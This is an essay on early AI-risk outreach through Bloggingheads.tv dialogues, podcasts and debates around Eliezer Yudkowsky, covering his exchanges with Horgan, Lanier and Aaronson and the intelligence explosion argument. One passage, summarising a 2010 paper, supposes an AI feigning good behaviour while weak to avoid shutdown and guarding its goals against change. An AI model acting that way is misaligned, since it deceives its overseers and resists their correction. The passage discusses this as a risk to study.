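# Early Video, Podcast and Online Debate Outreach on AI Risk Before 2014

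## The people, websites and ideas behind the recordings

Between 2008 and 2013, a small group of people who thought advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might endanger humanity argued their case in web videos, podcasts and filmed debates. Most of them had ties to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit. Eliezer Yudkowsky did most of the talking. The best-known recordings are from Bloggingheads.tv, a website that published webcam conversations of about an hour between two people. Others include podcast interviews, conference talks and a live debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson.

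Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. From 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky started at Stanford University with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. In December 2012 a separate organisation, Singularity University, acquired the Summit, and the Institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the following month. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute judged that the community of supporters had grown large enough to supply qualified researchers, if it could raise the money to hire them, and MIRI described its new website as reflecting a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.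 Nearly all the recordings date from the movement-building years.

Yudkowsky was in his late twenties when the first of these conversations went online. He had never attended college, and had made his name by writing long posts, almost daily for a time, on the blog Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 he opened his own blog and forum, Less Wrong. Hanson, who shared Overcoming Bias with him, taught economics at George Mason University and was known for his work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. In late 2008 the two argued in a long series of blog posts over whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which Hanson doubted. Their later book collects those posts and adds a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

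### The argument

What Yudkowsky brought to the microphone was a claim about power joined to a claim about goals.

The claim about power goes back to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine clever enough to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, and would soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky later stated the condition for it simply in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Suppose an AI makes an improvement of a certain size, and the added ability lets it find further improvements *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, the process dies out, and all the follow-up gains together add up to no more than the original one. If *k* stays at 1.1, the fiftieth follow-up gain is about 117 times the original. An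 intelligence explosion requires *k* to stay above 1 for long enough. "Foom" was the informal name for the case where it does and one AI project gets far ahead of the rest of the world.

Nobody had measured *k*, so Yudkowsky argued from indirect evidence. He told Horgan that computer chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players, though one might have expected diminishing returns near the human level. Human ancestors did not need exponentially larger brains to surpass chimpanzees. Nerve fibres carry signals at around a millionth of the speed of light, and he saw no reason to think the brain's "software" was any closer to the optimum than its hardware. These are decent reasons to believe that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. They are weaker evidence of how fast an AI would get there, since people, not the programs themselves, made the improvements in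 computer chess.

The Institute set out its official version in a short paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) conceded that an AI might use up the easy improvements early and then slow down. They still expected a fast rise in its abilities, partly because of hardware. If software is what's missing, and computers keep getting cheaper while people look for it, whoever finds it may be able to run many fast copies of the AI at once. Safety measures might then come too late.

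The paper attributed the danger to an AI whose goals were indifferent to people, and dismissed the robot rebellion of science fiction. People need energy and materials to live, and a very capable AI could use these for something else. Such a system might also behave well while it was weak, because being shut down would stop it from pursuing its goals, so good behaviour early on would do little to prove that it was safe.

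The proposed remedy was "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI designed so that its goals are good for humanity and remain so as it rewrites itself. The paper gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people killed. An AI able to predict the effects of its own modifications should protect its goals in the same way. This is reassuring only if the goals were right to begin with, since the same reasoning would lead an AI to protect bad ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought the right goals would be very hard to write down, because human values are complicated in ways that people cannot see by introspection. They thought the AI might have to learn those values by studying humans.

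The paper gave no date for any of this. It said that nobody could be very confident that human-level AI would arrive within the next few decades, or rule it out.

The people who debated Yudkowsky on camera accepted parts of this argument and rejected others. Jaron Lanier and Massimo Pigliucci doubted that it made sense to speak of machines thinking as people do. Scott Aaronson objected mainly to the timescale, and Hanson to the idea of a sudden, local takeoff.

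### Kurzweil's forecast

Many hosts and viewers came to these conversations with a different theory in mind, Kurzweil's. He was by far the most famous person associated with the word "Singularity", and he had predicted human-level AI by about 2030 and machines vastly more intelligent than people by 2045. He arrived at these dates by extending trends in computing hardware, above all Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

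Before any of the recordings were made, Yudkowsky (2007) had sorted talk of the Singularity into three schools. Kurzweil's, which Yudkowsky called Accelerating Change, holds in its strong form that technology follows smooth curves, so one can predict roughly when AI will arrive. The Event Horizon school, which he traced to the writer Vernor Vinge, holds that nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear, because one would have to be that smart oneself. The third, the Intelligence Explosion, was Good's idea and Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky argued that the strong versions contradict one another. Anyone who extrapolates Moore's Law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is assuming that superhuman engineers would not change the pace of engineering.

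Yudkowsky gave Horgan a longer list of his differences with Kurzweil. He said that AI is a software problem and that Moore's Law cannot predict when it will arrive. He did not expect the first superhuman minds to come from people merging with machines or from copying the brain. He also said, "I think outcomes are not good by default", which is the difference that matters most for AI risk. Kurzweil told his readers that a wonderful future was on its way, while Yudkowsky thought that a good outcome was possible but would take hard work, and that the people in a position to do the work might have little immediate reason to. By then he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings.

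The distinction between the theories predates that interview, which took place well after the Bloggingheads years. The 2007 essay already separates them, and the 2010 paper says in its opening section that AI is probably a software problem that will not "fall to Moore's Law".

Still, the confusion was easy to fall into, because the Institute had "Singularity" in its name and had started its conference with Kurzweil. Horgan admitted that his 2008 conversation with Yudkowsky "didn't go well, because I assumed he was a disciple" of Kurzweil. Sympathetic viewers made a similar mistake. The blog post *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008) urged everyone to watch Yudkowsky's conversation with Lanier, then reprinted its author's column about Kurzweil's predictions as further reading on the same issues. The column treated the hardware forecast and the intelligence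 explosion as one theory and credited it to Kurzweil "and a growing number of other futurists".

### How Bloggingheads.tv worked

The journalists Robert Wright and Mickey Kaus launched Bloggingheads.tv on 1 November 2005 and were at first its only speakers. Its staff always numbered fewer than ten, but the site eventually featured more than a thousand contributors, mostly journalists, academics and bloggers. It called its conversations "diavlogs", a blend of "dialog" and "vlog" (video blog).

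The set-up was cheap because neither speaker had to travel or visit a studio. Before his first appearance, the science writer Carl Zimmer (2007) explained in *From blogger to blogginghead* that each speaker looked into a computer camera while talking to the other by telephone, and that the two talked for an hour about whatever they liked. Horgan and a fellow science writer, George Johnson, were the regular hosts of the weekly science programme, Science Saturday, and Zimmer expected to record at midday on Friday for a weekend showing. The routine had hardly changed three years later. The page for an episode by Horgan and Johnson (2010), *Science Saturday*, lists it as recorded on 5 November and posted the next day.

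Recordings were posted a day after they were made, which left little time for corrections. In *Bloggingheads Is Up* (2007), Zimmer regretted that he could not strike out his spoken errors as he would on a blog, and invited viewers to check his facts in the comment thread. The equipment failed fairly often. After his own appearance, Hanson wrote in *BloggingHeads Hanson & Wilkinson* that he needed a better camera and a more reliable phone line. He added that the hour had felt short and he could have gone on all day. When Yudkowsky talked with the writer Will Wilkinson, the video cut out at 47 minutes and 37 seconds, and viewers had to download the audio to hear the rest.

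Editors divided each hour-long conversation into topics a few minutes long and placed links to them under the video, so viewers could skip to the parts they wanted. The topics in the Lanier conversation included "Is there anything but quarks?" and "Microsoft's Clippy as pure expression of AI culture", Clippy being the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office. Viewers could also choose a start and stop time and send a friend a link to that clip or embed it on a blog. Anyone could watch without an account, but the comments and discussion forum added in an October 2006 redesign required free registration. Viewers could also download the conversations, including as MP3 audio.

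In January 2007 a loose group of investors led by the cable television pioneer Bob Rosencrans put money into the site, which then expanded its programming quickly. On 24 October 2007 the *New York Times* began showing selected clips in the Opinion part of its video section. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit noted in *Percontations* that the Templeton Foundation, which is known for funding work on science and religion, paid for a series of the same name. The foundation's sponsorship extended to Yudkowsky's conversation with Aaronson. The site's standing among scientists suffered in September 2009, when four prominent science bloggers said they would no longer appear, in protest at its handling of creationist guests.

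Speakers sometimes had a say in whom the site paired them with. In 2009 Yudkowsky asked Less Wrong readers, in *With whom shall I diavlog?*, whom they most wanted to see him talk to. He warned them that the site could not get the President of France but had "some street cred with mid-rank celebrities and academics". Readers proposed dozens of people, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the statistician Andrew Gelman, Aaronson and Hanson. Aaronson and Gelman both appeared with Yudkowsky by the end of the year. One reader objected to Hanson, arguing that a conversation between two insiders would add little to what was already on the blogs.

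### Podcasts and video hosts

In late 2009, YouTube limited most uploads to about ten minutes, which made long conversations awkward to publish there. When Less Wrong readers put questions to Yudkowsky that year, he answered in thirty separate clips. *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* directed viewers to a rival host, Vimeo, for the fifth answer because YouTube would not accept it. The organiser also offered the whole set as an 800-megabyte download, which was slow on many home connections of the time. Vimeo carried full-length interviews as well. *John Horgan On The End Of Science* presents one of them, an episode of Nikola Danaylov's series Singularity 1on1 in which Horgan answers questions.

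Audio was easier. A podcast is a series of sound files listed in a feed, which is a small file on the web. The listener's software checks the feed and downloads new episodes, often to a portable player. Length mattered much less because the files were smaller and people could listen on a commute. Interviewers could also record wherever their guests were. Stephen Euin Cobb (2009) recorded half an hour with Yudkowsky at the Singularity Summit in New York and released it just over three weeks later on his podcast, The Future And You.

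### The recordings in order

- **2008:** Horgan interviews Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads.tv.
- **By 2 November 2008:** Yudkowsky and Lanier, a computer scientist, talk on Bloggingheads.tv for about 85 minutes.
- **Late 2008:** Yudkowsky interviews Aubrey de Grey, who researches ageing, on Bloggingheads.tv.
- **Early 2009:** Yudkowsky and Wilkinson talk on Bloggingheads.tv.
- **March and May 2009:** Yudkowsky and the astrophysicist Adam Frank hold two conversations on Bloggingheads.tv.
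- **August 2009:** Yudkowsky and Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, talk on Bloggingheads.tv.
- **October 2009:** Yudkowsky, de Grey and Thiel share a panel at the Singularity Summit in New York, which The New Atlantis covered.
- **October 2009:** Gelman (2009), in *My bloggingheads conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, announces their Bloggingheads.tv conversation.
- **About October 2009:** Yudkowsky joins a panel on robotics on the Canadian television programme The Agenda, listed in PIRSA's *Talks by Eliezer Yudkowsky*.
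- **28 October 2009:** Cobb releases his podcast interview with Yudkowsky.
- **December 2009:** Yudkowsky films his answers to Less Wrong readers.
- **2010:** Yudkowsky and Pigliucci, a philosopher, talk on Bloggingheads.tv.
- **2011:** Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the intelligence explosion in person.
- **January 2013:** MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) makes the Pigliucci conversation available as text, the work of volunteers.
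- **May 2013:** Volunteers do the same for the Aaronson conversation, in MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013).

Several of these conversations have little to do with AI risk. In *BHTV*, Yudkowsky explained that the site had picked him to interview de Grey about the basic science of preventing ageing. The two already agreed about most things, and de Grey did most of the talking. Yudkowsky and Wilkinson talked about Barack Obama for the first 23 minutes and then turned to rationality. Yudkowsky and Frank, whose book *The Constant Fire* deals with science and religion, discussed whether religious experience is compatible with science and worth trying to salvage. Even the conversation with Aaronson was only partly about AI. In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson described it as mostly about the Singularity and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

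## Two dialogues of 2008: John Horgan and Jaron Lanier

The first two people to question Yudkowsky about AI on Bloggingheads.tv both told him that his beliefs looked religious. Horgan, a science journalist, thought people believed in the Singularity because they longed for it. Lanier, a computer scientist, thought AI researchers had turned a useful way of talking about computers into a creed about people.

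### Horgan, June 2008

Yudkowsky posted a link to the Horgan conversation on Overcoming Bias on 7 June 2008. Horgan had just published an attack on the whole subject, *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), in a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The blog Thinking as a Hobby (2008) quoted from it on 4 June, so the article is a good guide to what Horgan thought when he recorded the conversation.

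He began the article by admitting that he was 54, had a bad knee and a worse memory, and would love to believe in the Singularity. He wrote that it came in many versions, "like paradise". He meant Kurzweil's version and others like it, in which people first improve their brains with chips and later upload their minds into computers to live forever.

Horgan's scientific objection was about the brain. Enthusiasts estimated its computing power by multiplying the number of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, by the rate at which electrical pulses cross them. A quadrillion synapses handling ten pulses a second gives ten quadrillion operations a second, and Horgan agreed that supercomputers would pass that figure within a decade if trends continued. But this estimate counts only the pulses. Many kinds of chemicals also alter how the brain works, and its connections constantly form and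 dissolve. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman told him that the same stimulus never produces the same set of signals twice, and nobody knew how any of this activity produced a conscious mind.

John Messerly's essay *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), summarised the next step in Horgan's argument. Horgan called the missing knowledge the neural code, roughly the rules by which the brain's signals carry thoughts and memories, and thought it the hardest problem in science. He also suspected that each person's mind was so particular that moving it from a brain to another medium would be exceedingly difficult. He concluded that the Singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He borrowed the phrase "the rapture for nerds" from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, which refers to the belief that Jesus will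 carry the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Andrew Sullivan's blog, The Dish, presented this passage as Horgan's "bottom line" in a post titled *The Singularity* (2008), on the same day that Yudkowsky posted his link.

This is a good argument against uploading, which requires reading and copying a working brain. It has much less force against the kind of AI that worried Yudkowsky, because a program designed from scratch doesn't need the neural code. He later told Horgan that he didn't expect the first strong AIs to come out of neuroscience, just as the first aeroplanes didn't look like birds.

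Some of the evidence in the *IEEE Spectrum* article was directly about AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, admitted to Horgan that there were no intelligent machines. He said the most powerful computers lacked a toddler's common sense and could not tell cats from dogs unless somebody painstakingly programmed them to. This was a fair description of AI in 2008, but within about six years, programs that learned from labelled photographs could reliably tell cats from dogs.

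The history of AI also supported Horgan's doubts. Half a century earlier, Minsky and another pioneer, Herbert Simon, had predicted that computers would exceed human intelligence within a generation. In the dialogue, Horgan brought up a later disappointment, the Japanese government's Fifth Generation project, which set out in the 1980s to build intelligent computers. According to one viewer, Yudkowsky answered that we can learn little from the failures of the 1980s about what will happen over the next ten thousand years. Another viewer wrote that Horgan would have told the Wright brothers to give up because so many people had failed before them.

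The answer is correct but incomplete. A record of failed predictions is a reason to distrust the next confident date, so it counts heavily against Kurzweil. Yudkowsky didn't rest his case on a date, but he did want people to start work on the problem now, and that requires some reason to think the wait will be much shorter than ten thousand years.

In his introduction to their written interview years later, Horgan took back the assumption that had spoiled this dialogue, that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil, and called Yudkowsky "no one's follower". He still compared his beliefs to religion. Horgan's two examples of smart people who believe things he finds preposterous were Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

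The mistake mattered because the charge of wishful thinking fits Kurzweil quite well. Kurzweil promised immortality and took care of his health to live long enough to see it. Yudkowsky made no such promise and was less optimistic than the opponent Horgan had prepared for.

Viewers on Overcoming Bias disagreed about who had done better. One thought Horgan was a sloppy thinker but had won, if the contest was over the credibility of AI research. This viewer considered the charge of "apocalyptic religion" illogical but devastating, and advised Yudkowsky to prepare an answer to it, at least if he cared about convincing people outside the field, because he would certainly hear it again.

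Another commenter rejected a complaint that nine-tenths of the interview had been a waste. Plenty of people remembered the Fifth Generation project, the commenter wrote, and it was worth an hour for Yudkowsky to explain to a new audience why it was a poor guide to the future. The commenter also thought Horgan had prepared at least as much as most topics require. Yudkowsky's regular readers were wrong to hold Horgan to their own standards, the commenter argued, because an ordinary journalist could hardly be expected to know which futurist held which view.

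The two verdicts are more compatible than they seem, because someone new to Friendly AI could have learned what it was from this conversation and still thought it sounded like a cult.

### Lanier, November 2008

Lanier was a harder opponent to prepare for. He had done pioneering work on virtual reality, was doing research for Microsoft, and had been arguing with believers in AI for many years. Yudkowsky posted the link to their conversation on 1 November 2008.

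Eight years earlier, in an essay for *Wired* called "One-Half of a Manifesto", Lanier had attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008), the notes of a group that met to discuss the essay, reproduces the start of his list of these beliefs. A cybernetic totalist thinks that patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality, and that people are nothing more than such patterns. Lanier called cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, a great metaphor, but he objected to treating it as the only one. He compared the difference to that between "humble science and dogmatic religion".

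The conversation began with whether people are machines and whether machines can be people. Lanier and Yudkowsky disagreed early on about how the brain thinks. Lanier quoted advice he attributed to the chemist Linus Pauling, that the way to have good ideas is to have lots of ideas and throw the bad ones away. On this view, thinking resembles a genetic algorithm, a program that generates variations and keeps the ones that do best. Yudkowsky said the brain does something else. At least one viewer thought he was doubting that the brain had evolved, until others explained that the argument was about how it works.

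Lanier also made it fairly clear that he didn't consider Yudkowsky a humanist, and Yudkowsky protested that he was one. They meant different things by the word. One viewer explained that Yudkowsky kept the values of traditional humanism and dropped its metaphysics, whereas Lanier seemed to think the values needed the metaphysics, particularly the idea that a person has something no account of a machine could include. If Lanier was right, a successful theory of the mind as a machine would be a moral disaster as well as a scientific mistake, which would explain why he treated the question as more than a technical one.

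They went on to discuss consciousness and reductionism, here the view that everything, including minds, is made of simple physical parts and that science can explain it in terms of those parts. Lanier said that consciousness was not a phenomenon, which sounded to many viewers like an evasion.

The best defence of Lanier's position came from a viewer who had spent the conversation waiting for Yudkowsky to make it "collapse like a house of cards". After some thought, he offered an analogy. In one form, Goldbach's conjecture states that every whole number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Nobody had proved it, but it had held in every case that anyone had checked. Someone who can't find three primes that add up to 20,145 should therefore assume that they haven't looked hard enough. But if the question is which three primes add up to North Dakota, more searching won't help, and the evidence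 for the conjecture is irrelevant, because North Dakota isn't a number. Consciousness may be a similar case, because science explains the objects that we perceive, and consciousness is the perceiving. A scientist who says "we have explained everything else, so we will explain this too" may then be relying on evidence that doesn't apply.

The viewer wasn't sure he agreed with this argument, and there is reason for doubt. Everybody knows that North Dakota is a state, but whether consciousness is beyond ordinary explanation is still in dispute. The analogy therefore shows that Lanier's position is coherent, but not that it is correct. Anaesthetics switch off consciousness and brain injuries change it, as one would expect if science could study it.

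Another commenter pointed out that Lanier could have taken other positions. He could have held that nature is all there is while doubting that everything reduces to its smallest parts, or accepted reductionism while doubting that computation is the right model of the brain. The commenter recommended several critics from inside the field, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientist Terry Winograd, as better reading than another debate about consciousness. An AI without consciousness could still design weapons or run a company, so even if Lanier was completely right about consciousness, he had not shown that machines would stay harmless.

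Lanier then objected that a three-digit IQ score gives a false impression of precision. A viewer replied that rounding the score would only add more error, and that you can ignore a digit you don't want but can't recover one that somebody has thrown away. The viewer is right about rounding, but Lanier's complaint still holds if people treat a difference of two or three points as meaningful when the test can't measure that finely. Still, the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on test scores, only on the rough idea that some minds are far more capable than others.

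### Ideology and Clippy

In the last part of the conversation, Lanier attacked the "ideology" of AI research and Yudkowsky defended it. Lanier made his strongest argument here, a practical one.

Lanier had put it sharply in an article for the website Edge. Edge's *Man Versus Machine* (2008) reproduces a few lines of the article in an item dated the same day as Yudkowsky's link. Lanier wrote that treating technology as though it were autonomous is "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", and that machine autonomy is no different from people giving up responsibility. If a bank's computer refuses someone a loan, somebody chose the rule and somebody chose to obey it, and saying that the computer decided excuses them both. The argument was timely because the financial system had nearly collapsed that autumn. In the dialogue Lanier seemed to blame the crisis largely on financiers who had relied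 on models that were far too simple. One viewer found this odd given Lanier's enthusiasm for Obama, whom the viewer expected to try to manage the whole economy from above.

Lanier made the same complaint about Clippy, the Microsoft Office paperclip, which he blamed on the culture of AI research. He argued that people who believe a program can understand its users write worse software than people who think of a program as a tool, and that they were likely to keep doing so.

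Several commenters found this ridiculous. One was amazed that anyone would give up on superintelligent machines because of a paperclip. Lanier's point was more reasonable than that, because Clippy is decent evidence of a habit of mind among programmers. But we can't infer from a list of bad products whether a good one is possible. And if the habit is as common as he thought, that seems like a reason to worry more about what such programmers might build with more powerful machines.

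### Where the questions stalled

Yudkowsky asked Lanier what he believed and why. This method works well with someone who agrees that beliefs should be true and have reasons behind them, but Lanier wouldn't quite agree to that.

Early on, Yudkowsky asked Lanier whether he could name something he believed that was untrue. The question was a fairly friendly trap, since anyone who says "I believe this, but it's false" is either contradicting himself or using "believe" to mean something else, such as "find it useful to act as if". Lanier appeared content with something like that other meaning. According to one viewer, about twenty minutes in he said outright that he accepted a belief without justification, then denied that justification was the issue. This baffled the viewer, because Lanier had begun by demanding higher standards of evidence from people in AI. The viewer thought Lanier could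 easily have defended the belief and moved on.

Yudkowsky and Lanier had a similar misunderstanding about religion. When Lanier called AI people religious, Yudkowsky thought he meant that one of their beliefs was false, and wanted to know which. One commenter thought Lanier had no particular belief in mind. On this reading, science works best at the edge of what people already know, where many established facts surround a single unknown. The commenter took Lanier to mean that anyone who tries to settle the nature of mind or the far future has to guess at so much that reason is little help, whatever they conclude, and that religious people reason this way.

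This is a respectable position, and Lanier could have stated it in two sentences. Yudkowsky might then have asked how many unknowns are too many, or whether someone who has to decide anyway may guess. Instead of answering, Lanier kept saying that he had been having this discussion for decades and suggested other conversations they might have. About half an hour in, he denied having made a statement, but an attentive viewer insisted that he had.

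Lanier may have thought that arguing was pointless. He had written about opponents of exactly this kind in *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves just like a person but has no conscious experience. Lanier joked that real zombies exist, that you can detect them only if they are philosophers, because they have a different philosophy, and that Daniel Dennett, who thinks science can fully explain consciousness, is obviously one. Lanier considered arguing with them "generally futile", although he had found some value in it. The joke has a serious side, because if you think the existence of experience is the most obvious fact there is, you can't offer any evidence for it to somebody who seems not to see it. A viewer gave what he described as Dennett's stock reply, that he does have a soul, but it is made of lots of tiny robots.

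When Yudkowsky posted the link, he apologised that he had ended up interviewing Lanier more than debating him, and said that he had been "a little too reluctant to interrupt". He added that readers could at least see the sort of questions he used and how Lanier responded to them.

Not everyone saw it that way. A viewer later encouraged Yudkowsky to record a conversation with the neuroscientist Christof Koch, and to be aggressive, as he had been with Lanier, rather than deferential, as he had been with Aubrey de Grey. Others praised his patience, which one called superhuman. Another thought the remark about interrupting was an excuse made up afterwards for a defeat.

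### Laughter and experience

Lanier laughed a great deal, and viewers argued about this almost as much as about consciousness.

The harshest commenters thought laughter was Lanier's main method of persuasion. They said that by laughing at a question, he told the audience it was silly without having to explain why. One commenter felt that Lanier was using charm and good humour to appeal to the commenter's biases, which made Yudkowsky's requests for a clear premise seem rude. Another had noticed that a few regular speakers on Bloggingheads.tv laughed constantly, seemed very likeable and rarely had to defend anything. A third wondered whether the laughter hid something Lanier found uncomfortable to discuss.

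A viewer who had met Lanier more than ten years earlier interpreted his laughter differently, as that of a polite but frustrated man. She thought he had decided early on that he and Yudkowsky shared too few premises for a real discussion, and was too good-natured to say so bluntly. She admitted that she liked him and that this might bias her judgement. She also noticed that when Lanier rejected the term "AI" altogether, he laughed at the look on Yudkowsky's face, which a transcript would not have shown.

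Randall Reetz, who came across the video on another website, attributed the laughter to nerves. In *Future Salon speakers Jaron Lanier and Eliezer Yudkowsky square off*, he warned his readers about the awkward "nerd" laughter and thought a television comedy show could do a lot with the pair, but he respected both men. It is probably impossible to tell from the recording alone whether the laughter came from nerves, manners or tactics, and the effect on the audience would have been similar in any case.

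Lanier's appeals to his own experience were easier to judge. He kept mentioning what he had built and how long he had worked in the field. Several viewers found this obnoxious, and one remarked that having a discussion for decades shows only that it was a long discussion. That seems a bit unfair, because Lanier's experience was good evidence about what goes wrong when programmers believe their software is clever. But it was of little use on whether science can explain consciousness, since a career in virtual reality gives no special authority on that subject.

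The defender who had met him also interpreted this more kindly. She thought Lanier saw himself as an engineer who tests ideas by building things, and saw Yudkowsky as a theorist, or even a kind of artist. Another commenter agreed about the roles but found the result strange, since Lanier, the engineer, kept refusing to talk about specifics.

Some viewers said Yudkowsky had lost. One told him that his tools were too narrow for an opponent with Lanier's breadth, and was worried to see every other comment taking Yudkowsky's side. Another, more scathing, wrote that Yudkowsky was helpless with anything that didn't fit into neat logical categories, that building AI was a job for engineers who knew more mathematics than he did, and that his arguments rested on imagined evidence about machines nobody had ever seen. The remark about mathematics is the same kind of argument as Lanier's talk of his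 decades in the field. The remark about evidence deserves more attention, because no such machine existed in 2008 and all of Yudkowsky's evidence was indirect.

Most of the commenters sided with Yudkowsky, but they were commenting on his own blog, so their numbers are weak evidence of how the rest of the audience saw the conversation. The comments from people who reported a change of mind are more informative. One had expected to sympathise with Lanier but found his reasoning circular. Another had always been put off by people who talk about AI and the Singularity, but felt more sympathy for them after seeing how badly Lanier defended himself. Both changed their minds because of how Lanier argued, and neither credited a particular argument of Yudkowsky's.

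One commenter was troubled that neither man had changed his position. Readers of Overcoming Bias knew a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann about two people who begin with the same prior probabilities and reason correctly. If each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows, and so on, they can't go on disagreeing. She asked why Lanier and Yudkowsky hadn't come closer together, and why the audience hadn't moved towards Lanier. Somebody answered that he would have had to give up his entire view of the world, and that this would have hurt too much. A simpler explanation may be that the theorem's conditions are very strict, and two people who can't agree on what "humanist" or "belief" means are far from meeting them.

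### The charge of religion

Horgan repeated his charge in a 2009 essay, "Science Cult", which a writer for Scientific American later quoted. He admitted that part of him enjoyed imagining an IQ of 1,000, but called the Singularity movement "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". At 62 he revised his *IEEE Spectrum* article as *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, changing the opening comparison with paradise to one with heaven.

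The resemblance is close enough that scholars of religion have studied it. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and Cole-Turner, in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compared the future they expect with the one in popular American evangelical Christianity. Other scholars have traced belief in a world transformed by AI back to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. They may well be right about where the belief came from, but a belief with disreputable origins can still be true, and what a self-improving program would do depends on facts about programs.

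In the written interview, Horgan called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracted people from climate change, war and inequality. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people", and that some people will be escapists whatever the truth about AI turns out to be. He compared this to refusing to believe in goblins in the closet because only foolish people believe in them, when the rational thing to do is to open the closet and look.

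The reasoning is Bayesian. An observation should change your mind about a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true, or the reverse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think the chance of an intelligence explosion is 50 per cent, and then discover that many of the people who believe in it are hoping for eternal life. If no intelligence explosion is coming, you might give a 90 per cent chance to finding such people among the believers. If one is coming, the chance might be 80 per cent, since the idea would attract them anyway. The discovery should then lower your estimate only slightly, from 50 per cent to about 47.

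Horgan's charge has more merit than this allows. Very few people in 2008 could check the claim for themselves. A viewer with no training in computer science had to rely partly on who believed it and how they had come to believe it. If the believers would have believed it whether or not it was true, their confidence is not evidence for it, however clever they are. So the charge is a fair reason to give less weight to enthusiasts' opinions, but it doesn't justify ignoring the arguments if one can follow them.

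Pointing out how gloomy he was would not have helped Yudkowsky much against the charge, because apocalyptic religions also predict disasters, and they often include a small group of people who know how to avoid the worst. His better defence was that he could describe how he might be wrong. He told Horgan that it was conceivable that all his institute's work would come to nothing. There might be no intelligence explosion, or the methods that people develop for controlling weak AIs might also work on strong ones, or any sufficiently advanced AI might inevitably be nice. Nobody could test these possibilities in 2008, but later events could settle them.

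Several commenters also turned the charge on Lanier, finding it odd that he called other people religious while insisting that consciousness was beyond explanation. Reetz agreed. He was fairly sure that Lanier was the more religious of the two, and couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had failed to notice or was too nice to mention it. But he also described Yudkowsky as a scientist who can't help "wanting to build a God", and compared the debate to one between a Baptist minister and a Catholic priest, each convinced that he was the objective one. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought that people overuse the comparison with religion and that it fitted neither man.

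Lanier's version of the charge is harder to dismiss than Horgan's, because it concerns how much anyone can know, whatever their motives. Lanier was right that the unknowns were enormous. Yudkowsky agreed, but he thought this ignorance called for a wide range of estimates, whereas Lanier preferred to talk about the software that people were already using. Yudkowsky told Horgan that nobody had a graph of progress towards the point at which AI could strongly improve itself, or any idea where that point lay, so nobody could know whether it was near or far away.

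## Scott Aaronson, 2009: a disagreement about how soon

Aaronson studies which problems computers, including quantum computers, can solve in a reasonable time. He shared more of Yudkowsky's premises than Horgan or Lanier had. He knew of no principle that would rule out superhuman AI, and he thought Yudkowsky's questions were important. When the two talked in August 2009, their main disagreement about AI was how long it would take. Yudkowsky estimated roughly one to ten decades, while Aaronson said that, for all he knew, it could be thousands of years.

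How much attention the Singularity deserves depends heavily on which of them was right about the timing. Aaronson told his readers afterwards that if you believed the Singularity was near, and that people had even a fighting chance of influencing it, it was sensible to be "really, really obsessed" with it. So he didn't object to Yudkowsky's priorities, given Yudkowsky's beliefs.

### Reasons for a long wait

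Aaronson had already published his doubts in *The Singularity Is Far*, an essay whose title answered Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. He accepted that people might build superintelligent AI within a century, but thought this less likely than enthusiasts supposed and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty or climate change. Hanson quoted more of the essay in *Aaronson on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias. Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" amid malice, stupidity and greed, rather than the exponential curves Kurzweil saw.

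He also cited the Doomsday Argument. If you think of yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live, you should not expect to be among the first tiny fraction, so you should doubt that vastly more people are still to come. A Less Wrong reader objected that this is poor evidence against a near-term Singularity. The reader was right, because a Singularity that soon ended ordinary human life would fit the argument.

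One reader at Overcoming Bias complained that Aaronson had talked of centuries or even millennia without justification. Aaronson meant the figure as an admission of ignorance rather than a forecast. He said his "uncertainty was in the exponent", meaning that if the wait is 10 to the power *x* years, he was unsure about *x*.

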